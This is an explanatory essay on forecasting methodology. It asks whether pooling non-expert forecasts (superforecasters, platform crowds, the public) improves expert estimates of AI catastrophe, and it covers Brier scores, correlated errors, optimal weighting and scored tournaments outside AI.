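# Does aggregating non-expert opinion improve long-range forecasts of AI risk?

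## The forecasts, the forecasters and how accuracy is measured

Forecasts of AI risk estimate how far artificial intelligence will advance, how soon, and with what chance of disaster. They come as dates or probabilities, and people cite them in arguments over how much governments should spend on safety and whether AI development should slow down. The best-known ones come from people who build or study AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert in that survey puts the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if progress is slow. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

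Suppose an official who works with the 10% figure is given a second number, the pooled forecast of several hundred people with no expertise in AI. Pooling, or aggregation, means combining many forecasts into one, for instance by taking the median. The second number could improve the official's estimate, since experts may share blind spots and averaging many guesses tends to cancel individual mistakes. It could also make the estimate worse by diluting knowledge with ignorance. To judge which is more likely, the official needs to know who the several hundred people are, which question they answered, and how anyone could find out whether their number improved on the experts' number.

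### Who the non-experts are

A domain expert is someone who works on or studies the subject of the question. For AI this is a broad group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the survey series (LEAP) behind the figures above, counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts. Everyone else is a non-expert, an awkward category because it includes people with very different reasons to be taken seriously.

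Superforecasters have the strongest claim to forecasting skill. They are generalists who earned the label solely through their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of a group who had volunteered to forecast. They are experts in forecasting but usually not in AI. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) acknowledged in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that superforecasters' record shows accuracy only "over short time horizons". In practice, this mostly means questions with answers within about a year.

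Superforecasters vary a good deal in how much they know about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task), compares two groups. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an exceptional record who had engaged much more deeply with AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030, using the same definition. Samotsvety's knowledge of AI may not explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and people who already think AI matters are more likely to study it.

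Platform crowds are the self-selected users of forecasting sites and prediction markets. Metaculus, a site that collects and combines its users' forecasts, has nearly 2,000 responses to one question about the date of AGI. Its users have collectively done well on near-term politics and economics, but 80,000 Hours suspects they are unusually interested in AI. Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Traders who stake more money move the price more, so their views are not weighted equally. AI researchers can join either kind of platform, so these crowds are not purely non-expert.

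Finally, the general public means survey respondents not chosen for expertise or forecasting skill. They are less self-selected and have no track record.

These distinctions change the answer to the official's question and sometimes reverse its direction. LEAP's respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Someone who adjusted the expert figure toward non-expert opinion would raise it after consulting the superforecasters and lower it after consulting the public.

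### What the forecasts are about

AI forecasts also differ in how soon anyone can check them. A question resolves when its answer is known and forecasts can be scored. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the answer.

Forecasts of capability milestones have the shortest horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about the time-horizon benchmark of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benchmark rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and forecasters predicted how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened in April, the figure was 1.5 hours. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. A model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. Because such questions can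 give feedback this quickly, a forecaster who answers dozens of them a year soon has a useful track record.

Defining a milestone clearly enough to score forecasts often makes it less relevant. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of AI catastrophe forecasts, accept that skill at predicting milestones is real and measurable. But they point to a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. The fine print defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was so diluted that the forecast had little bearing on policy.

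Another forecast is the date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Surveys mostly cover neighbouring ideas such as AGI, and each uses its own definition. LEAP's definition requires a commercial system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves "yes" if more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050; superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. Metaculus users, whose definition includes robotics, had a median of 2033 in February 2026.

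The 17-year gap between Metaculus and LEAP's experts may reflect differences in question wording as well as disagreement between crowd and experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much wording alone can affect forecasts. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

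Forecasters get little feedback on these dates, since someone who says 2050 may wait 25 years for a score. Forecasts sometimes change a lot in the meantime. The Metaculus median, for example, has moved a long way since 2020, when it put AGI 50 years off. Such changes show that people changed their minds, and perhaps that they learned something, but they don't measure accuracy.

Forecasters get the least feedback on questions about catastrophe or extinction by 2100. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger, one of the XPT's organisers, defines extinction as no humans remaining and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The catastrophe question can be resolved before 2100 only if a catastrophe happens, and nobody would be alive to score the forecasts after an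 extinction. Answers come slowly even in the XPT, which was designed to mix short- and long-range questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute first scored the tournament, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to report something other than what they believed. In its common modern form, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

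If one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 30%, and the event happens, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster did better. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.09, and the first would have done better. Because a single question is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster, forecasters are compared on their average score over many questions.

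The score rewards honesty for a reason that takes one line of algebra. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster states *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the squared error in the forecast, which is zero only when *f* equals *p*. The last term is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. Moving the forecast away from *p* in either direction therefore makes the expected score worse.

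A related idea is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Brier included an early calibration check of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or higher, it rained only half the time, so they needed to adjust the probabilities they gave.

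Forecasts can be well calibrated but uninformative. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the rainy days from the dry ones. That constant forecast scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 (modern scores are half as large). The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored better, at 0.19.

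### Why a track record cannot test tiny probabilities

This works well enough for probabilities like 10% and 30%, but estimates of AI catastrophe are often far smaller. For instance, LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow.

A short track record is weak evidence of which forecaster is right about unlikely disasters, even when their forecasts differ by a factor of 100. Suppose one forecaster gives every disaster on a long list a 1 in 1,000 chance and another gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance. After 100 questions, the chance that no disaster has happened is about 90% if the first is right and 99.9% if the second is right, so seeing none hardly favours either. If the first is right, it takes about 3,000 questions for the chance of seeing no disasters to fall to 5%. Those questions must also be separate, comparable in kind and unlikely to come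 out the same way for a common reason.

The Brier score is little help in showing who judges rare events better. Each time a disaster fails to happen, the two forecasters' scores differ by about one millionth. If they say 10% and 30% on one ordinary question, their scores differ by at least 0.08, which is 80,000 times as much. Skill or luck on ordinary questions will therefore outweigh any difference in skill on rare events.

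Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how many forecasts it can take to detect errors about unlikely events. Forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster G knows them too but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. G is therefore wrong on only 1% of events, and only slightly, so F's average advantage in Brier score is of the order of 0.01³, or one millionth. Because luck affects the scores far more than this, they calculate that it would take a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F's record looks better. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, it would take a hundred million.

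The trillion figure is somewhat unfair to forecasters, because the thought experiment gives F and G different sets of events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the requirement falls to something like 80,000 questions, about 800 of them on events below 1%. That is still far more than any tournament has. Larger probabilities can be tested with far fewer questions. Some 30 comparable questions without a disaster would count heavily against a forecaster who had said 10% each time. But it would be hard to find 30, because no one has a stock of resolved cases that resemble an AI catastrophe.

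A forecaster's good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record would be little reason to take the prediction seriously. The same doubt now applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question is not yet known.

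The Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overstate its probability when asked to dwell on it. A difference between two groups' forecasts may therefore be partly due to how the survey asked the question.

A probability also may not show how much the forecaster knows, so pooling treats two forecasts of 25% as identical even if one rests on far more evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn observes that the 25% could come from someone with solid evidence, a quarter of which points towards catastrophe, or from someone with very little evidence that happens to split one to three.

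### What it would mean for a crowd to add something

A non-expert group's forecast is a useful addition to an expert forecast if the two combined are more accurate than the expert forecast alone. The group can meet this standard without being more accurate than the experts.

Suppose the experts say 10%, the crowd says 30%, and a simple average gives 20%. If events of this sort happen 18% of the time, the experts are off by 8 percentage points, the crowd by 12 and the average by only 2, so including the crowd improves the forecast even though the crowd is less accurate than the experts. If such events happen 12% of the time, the experts are off by 2 points and the average by 8, so including the crowd makes the forecast worse. The average is more accurate than the experts alone whenever the true rate is above 15%. In general, how much weight a crowd deserves depends on the size of each group's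 errors and how strongly those errors are correlated.

A crowd's median forecast should be compared with the experts' own pooled forecast. Pooling tends to improve accuracy by itself, so a crowd's median will often beat a typical individual expert, and that result shows little about whether the crowd knew anything the experts didn't. Nobody can run this test directly on forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The evidence has to come from questions that resolve sooner, with a judgment about how closely they resemble the question about catastrophe.

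Apart from accuracy, another reason to ask the public about AI risk is that people who will bear a risk have a claim to a say in whether to take it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still make different decisions, because they weigh security against innovation differently or tolerate different amounts of risk. A citizen who says that a 2% chance of catastrophe is far too high is judging how much risk is acceptable rather than making a forecast, so the statement can't be given a Brier score.

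Surveys sometimes combine predictions with value judgments. In the LEAP survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The groups may differ partly because they predict different outcomes and partly because they disagree about which outcomes are good, and experts have no special authority on the second question. The official with the 10% estimate could have good reason to ask the public whether that risk is tolerable without having any reason to change the estimate.

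## Theory: when less-informed opinions improve an expert forecast

The usual defence of crowds starts from a piece of algebra that holds for any group, however ignorant. If several people guess a number and someone averages the guesses, then

(average guess − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses.

The variance is the average squared distance between the individual guesses and their mean, so it measures how much people disagree. Because it can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The identity is also known as the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, proves it in a few lines as a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

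Suppose four people guess that AI will reach some milestone in 2028, 2035, 2042 and 2055, and it does so in 2025. They are wrong by 3, 10, 17 and 30 years, so their average squared error is 324.5. The guesses have a mean of 2040 and a variance of 99.5. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 225, which is the squared error of the mean guess, since 2040 is 15 years late.

Averaging did not reduce the error in years here. The four people missed by 15 years on average, and the crowd also missed by 15, because all four guessed too late and their errors could not cancel. The crowd has a lower squared error only because squaring gives so much weight to the 30-year miss. Two of the four were closer than the crowd. If all four had guessed 15 years earlier, they would have disagreed just as much, but the crowd would have been exactly right.

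More disagreement can even make a crowd's forecast worse. If the last person had said 2095 instead of 2055, the variance would have risen from 99.5 to 699.5 and the crowd's average forecast would have been 25 years too late. Romaniega criticises the social scientist Scott Page for overlooking this in a lecture that blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. A crowd whose members disagree widely can still be badly wrong if their average squared error is much larger than the variance. Page is more careful elsewhere, as Romaniega acknowledges, and warns in a book against choosing a team for its diversity alone.

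The same algebra applies to probabilities. If one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores average 0.05, while a pooled forecast of 20% scores 0.04. The identity doesn't cover medians, which AI surveys usually report, but a median date is also too late whenever more than half of the guesses are too late.

Beating the average member is therefore an easy test to pass. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, use a more general version of this test. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random, where the draw may favour more skilled members. They reanalysed a study of sports predictions whose experimenters had manipulated the betting information to make participants more biased. The crowd was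 not very accurate, but it still counted as wise because individuals were worse. An official who already has a pooled expert forecast needs to know whether the crowd improves on that forecast.

### Why a thousand people may be worth five

Averaging works best on mistakes that people make independently. Suppose that each person's error has variance *s*² and averages out to zero over many questions, and that any two people's errors have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together. The sum of *n* errors has *n* variance terms and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms, each equal to *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

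*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

As the crowd grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first term, the shared error, stays the same.

A crowd of *n* independent people would have an error variance of *s*²/*n*. Comparing the two expressions shows that *n* correlated forecasters are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0.2, ten people are worth 3.6 and a thousand are worth about five. A million are also worth about five, since the number can never exceed 1/*r*.

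Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They found that the upper limits on the precision and value of the information tend to be "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, examined how much one more expert adds when that expert's errors are correlated with the existing panel's. They describe Clemen and Winkler's answer, that another expert usually adds very little, as surprising.

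Correlations among real forecasters can be much higher than 0.2. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, at horizons of up to four quarters. They estimated correlations of about 0.8 for economic growth and 0.6 for inflation. For the next quarter's inflation, the average of five forecasts had a mean squared error about a third lower than that of a single forecast, and averaging fifteen lowered it by only another 6 percentage points. For growth, averaging fifteen forecasts lowered it by less than a fifth. Diebold, Mora and Shin also proved that the formula describes the average group of a given size even when some pairs of forecasters are more alike than others, as long as *s*² and *r* are suitable averages.

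Part of this correlation comes from shocks that no economist could have foreseen, which make all their forecasts wrong at once. An unexpected breakthrough would do the same to forecasts of AI. But the economists are professionals forecasting a familiar quantity at most a year ahead, so their correlations are a poor guide to what *r* would be for members of the public asked about AI in 2050.

The formula also shows that surveying more people shrinks the margin of error but not the error those people have in common. A poll of 5,000 people can measure what the public thinks precisely, but its small margin of error leaves out the shared error and so can make the forecast look more accurate than it is.

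### How much weight the crowd deserves

The official doesn't have to choose between the experts and the crowd, and can give each some weight. Let *e* be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the error in the experts' pooled forecast, *c* the same for the crowd's, and *q* the correlation between the two errors. Assume for now that neither forecast is biased. If the crowd gets a share *w* of the weight and the experts get the rest, the variance of the combined error is

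(1 − *w*)²*e*² + *w*²*c*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*qec*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight for the crowd:

*w* = (*e*² − *qec*) / (*e*² + *c*² − 2*qec*).

This is the two-forecast case of a formula associated with Bates and Granger, who published on the problem in 1969. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and Reid with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally.

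The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. When it is positive, the crowd should get positive weight only if the numerator is also positive, which requires the correlation between the errors, *q*, to be lower than the experts' error divided by the crowd's error, *e*/*c*. A crowd that is as accurate as the experts should get positive weight unless its errors are perfectly correlated with theirs. A crowd with errors ten times as large should get positive weight only if the correlation is below 0.1.

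Suppose the experts are typically off by 1 year and the crowd by 2. Adding the crowd's forecast then helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the crowd's best weight is about 10%, and including it cuts the error variance by about 4%. At 0.6, the formula gives the crowd a slightly negative weight, which would move the forecast away from the crowd's view. Without a very reliable estimate of the correlation, it is better to give the crowd no weight.

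Even a crowd that could improve the experts' forecast can make it worse if it gets too much weight. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, giving the crowd more than about 21% of the weight makes the combined forecast less accurate than the experts' alone, and a simple average of the two raises the error variance by 55%. For two unbiased forecasts, equal weights are optimal only when the errors are equally large. Diebold and colleagues note that simple averages have a surprisingly good record in economics, but economists in the same survey have similar information and errors of roughly similar size.

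The crowd's typical error of 2 years already includes the benefit of pooling. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.2, a very large crowd will have a typical error of 2 years when its members are individually off by about 4.5 years. Adding more people of the same sort would barely reduce the crowd's error further.

Recruiting different people could help more. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, ideally someone whose judgments are negatively correlated with the others'. So a less skilled person can be a better addition than a more skilled one. If the correlation between the crowd's errors and the experts' were −0.3, the best weight for the same crowd would be 26%, and including it at that weight would cut the error variance by 41%. The crowd's errors would be as large as before, but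 they would often offset the experts'.

### When the experts are biased

The analysis so far assumes that the experts' errors are purely random. If the experts also err in a consistent direction, the expected squared error of their forecast is its variance plus the square of the bias, and a crowd can help by moving the combined forecast in the opposite direction.

Suppose the experts' forecasts are on average 1 year too late and the crowd's are 2 years too early, with random errors of 1 and 2 years as before and a correlation of 0.6 between those errors. The experts alone have an expected squared error of 2. The best weight for the crowd is 24%, compared with zero at the same correlation when both groups were unbiased, and it reduces the expected squared error to about 1.3. If the crowd's forecasts were 2 years too late instead, any weight on them would increase the error.

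In all these cases, the crowd deserves some weight if the product of its error and the experts' error, averaged across questions, is smaller than the experts' average squared error. Late forecasts count as positive errors and early ones as negative, so opposite biases lower the average product and a shared bias raises it.

But anyone who knew the experts were a year late could subtract a year. That would reduce the expected squared error to 1, which is lower than adding the crowd achieves. A crowd with the opposite bias is most useful when people have reason to think the truth lies between the two forecasts but can't estimate the experts' bias directly.

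Inflation may be an example of this. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) cites evidence that the average expectation of a random sample of American households predicts changes in inflation over the next 12 months well, even though households know little macroeconomics. Households anticipated the surge of 2021 and 2022, while central bankers and other experts played down the possibility. An official who had given some weight to households' expectations would have been less surprised. But people who habitually expect high inflation will seem far-sighted whenever it rises, so we can't tell from a single episode whether households had foresight or a bias that happened to match the outcome.

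Forecasts about AI could be biased in either direction. People may go into AI research because they already expect a great deal from it, which would make their dates too early. Members of the public may assume that the next decade will resemble the last one, which would make their dates too late. If both biases exist, the truth probably lies between the two groups' forecasts, and some averaging would help. But if the experts' dates are about right and only the public's are too late, averaging would make the forecast worse. The two groups could disagree by the same amount in either case, so the size of the disagreement doesn't show whether averaging would help.

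### Whether diversity can make up for ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made a stronger claim for diversity. They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each "problem solver" was a rule consisting of three numbers from 1 to 12, which set how many steps ahead to check. The search moved to a higher point whenever a rule found one. When none of a rule's three checks found a higher point, the next rule took over from there, and the search ended when every rule in the group was stuck.

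Over 50 trials, groups of the ten individually best rules reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random rules reached 94.53. Hong and Page argued that the random groups did better because the best rules tend to resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places. They also offered a theorem to the same effect, which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. In her reading, it compares a group containing every kind of problem solver with a group of copies of the best one. By assumption, the first group can always find the answer and the best solver alone cannot. She reproduced the simulation result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves search algorithms, rather than to diversity. Her reason was that groups she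 built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

According to Romaniega, Kuehn replied that a simple tie-breaking rule would repair the error Thompson had found in the theorem. Romaniega answers that a tie-break only chooses between two places where everyone is stuck and gives nobody a way out of either. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, reaches the milder conclusion that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

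Even if Hong and Page are right, their result applies to a different task from forecasting. Their simulation compares each suggested point with the current one and keeps it only if it is higher, so bad suggestions do no harm. People who pool forecasts of AI in 2050 can't check which guess is closer to the truth, so every bad guess shifts the average. The rules in the simulation were also nearly equal in ability. In one run, the best rule scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The gap between an AI researcher and a randomly chosen survey respondent could be far larger.

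### Majority votes and shared evidence

Groups can also answer yes-or-no questions by voting. The best-known result about such votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, which in its basic form assumes that people vote independently and are each right more often than chance. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time in a group of three, about 84% in a group of 101 and more than 99.9% in a group of 1,001. Romaniega, who is critical of Hong and Page's theorem, regards Condorcet's as a real insight into collective decisions.

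The theorem works in reverse when people do worse than chance: adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters would be right on fewer than one question in a thousand. This could easily happen with AI. If most people judge a milestone by how slowly the field moved in the past and progress then speeds up, each person may be only slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be wrong.

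Independence between voters matters as much as individual accuracy. Suppose 1,001 people all take their answer from the same headline, and such headlines are right 55% of the time. Each person is right more often than chance, but the majority is also right only 55% of the time because everyone gives the same answer. Romaniega notes that later versions of the theorem allow for correlated votes.

Shared information also changes what a pooled probability should be. Suppose three people each give an event a 50% chance, then see evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each now says 75%. If they saw three separate pieces of evidence, someone who had all three would multiply the odds by 27 and say 96%. If they all read the same article, the right answer is still 75%. The three forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone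 how far to trust their agreement. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this problem for experts whose opinions depend on shared information. Some pooling methods push an average further from 50% to account for evidence that forecasters hold separately, which is a mistake if they have all read the same article.

People's opinions can become less independent when they talk to one another. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment by Lorenz and others in which people who could see one another's predictions gave more similar answers, and note that this can make the crowd perform worse. People who follow the news about AI see many predictions by others, including prominent researchers.

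If the public gets its views of AI mainly from experts, the crowd's forecast might be just the experts' forecast plus unrelated noise, such as errors in remembering an article. The crowd's error would then be the experts' error plus the noise, and the correlation between the two errors would be exactly *e*/*c*, the threshold at which the crowd's best weight reaches zero. So a crowd that only repeats the experts adds nothing, however large it is. To be useful, it must know something the experts have missed or make mistakes that offset theirs.

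### What the official would have to measure

To choose a weight, the official needs to know how large the non-experts' errors are compared with the experts', in which direction each group tends to be wrong, and how strongly their errors are correlated. The official can estimate all three from scored forecasts if both groups have answered the same questions, though the values for superforecasters may be very different from those for the public. The correlation is especially hard to estimate precisely. Only 38 questions had resolved when the XPT was first scored. If the correlation measured on 38 unrelated questions were 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. If the crowd's errors are twice as large as the experts' and neither group is biased, the best weight for the crowd could then be anywhere from 14% to zero.

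## Scored forecasts outside AI, from one year to twenty-five

Experts and non-experts have been forecasting wars, elections and epidemics for decades, and many of the questions they were asked have resolved. The official can use their scores to get some idea of how large each group's errors are, although most of the questions resolved within a year.

The best-known scores come from a tournament that began in 2011. Five university-based teams forecast world events for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

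The project recruited its forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They had to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. So most were not specialists in what they forecast, but they were far from a random sample of the public.

Participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts until a question closed. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them 45 minutes of training in probability. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% (60 people), known as superforecasters, in five teams of 12.

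The second-year scores below are averages for individuals, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. They use Brier's original scale, on which a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

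Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, which could distort these averages, but superforecasters still led by a wide margin after the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty. Nor did superforecasters slip back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if they had only been lucky in the first.

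Even over these few months, accuracy depended heavily on how far away the outcome was. In the first week, untrained individuals did only slightly better than someone who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions. The superforecasters' lead came from selection and teamwork together, so it doesn't apply to several hundred unselected people answering a survey alone.

### What the 30% claim compared

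None of those scores belongs to a domain expert. The well-known claim that superforecasters beat experts comes from a newspaper column. In November 2013, David Ignatius of the *Washington Post*, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper from the company Good Judgment, still gave the margin as "over 30%". Good Judgment grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions.

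People who repeat the claim usually cite a study by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. It covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two of Good Judgment's managers, point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. They don't know what data he had seen.

Goldstein's team compared two pooled forecasts. One was the price on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts with security clearances traded on the questions. The other was the Good Judgment Project's forecast, which came from an algorithm that combined people's latest survey answers. The algorithm gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile, then extremised the result (moved it further from 50%). The Project's forecast was 34.7%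 more accurate than the market price.

The 34.7% is therefore a real result, but it compares the analysts with the Good Judgment Project's mixture of superforecasters and regular forecasters, not with superforecasters alone. The two sides also pooled their opinions differently, which may explain much of the gap. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022; the first two names are usernames), an evidence review by the research consultancy Arb, found that the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when each group traded on its own prediction market. The plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

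A fair test would have run the same algorithm on the analysts' individual forecasts. Without those results, nobody knows how much of the 34.7% gap would remain. Arb thinks better pooling would have closed part of it. The first version of Arb's review called the winning side superforecasters. Arb corrected this after a reader objected and Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

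Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer some indirect evidence from the following year, when a prediction market only for superforecasters was about as accurate as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. But this combines two comparisons from different years, and the analysts took part in only one.

The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. Christian Ruhl, who has written about forecasting in government, noted in a comment on the review that the analysts chose which questions to answer. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. In that case, the market measured how well clever people with secret information forecast outside their own field.

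Scoring the analysts' written reports is harder still, because the reports rarely contain probabilities. In 2018, Stastny and Lehner asked five outside analysts to read the reports and infer probabilities from them, and concluded that the analysts' market was more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the five readers differed widely in accuracy. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also derived more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The scores may therefore reflect the readers' skill as much as the reports' accuracy. Anyone scoring what AI researchers write about risk will face the same difficulty whenever the researchers write "likely" or "conceivable" without giving a number.

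Arb found few studies that compare skilled generalists with experts. In the one it considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of that work, compared a pool of forecasters with a pool of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

A tie would still give an official reason to consult superforecasters, since a group as accurate as the experts nearly always deserves some weight. But Arb gave a 40% chance that, in more complex fields such as machine learning, recruiting competent practitioners who are keen on forecasting would work better than relying on generalists.

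### Laypeople and experts on COVID-19

The general public has a much weaker record than selected forecasters. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to predict the state of the COVID-19 pandemic at the end of the year, almost nine months away (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists recruited on social media. About half the laypeople came from a panel that matched the British population by age and sex.

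| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 |

For deaths, infections and the worldwide fatality rate, the medians of the 2,086 laypeople and the 140 experts erred in the same direction, and the laypeople's medians were further off. Any weighted average of the two medians would therefore have been less accurate than the experts' median alone.

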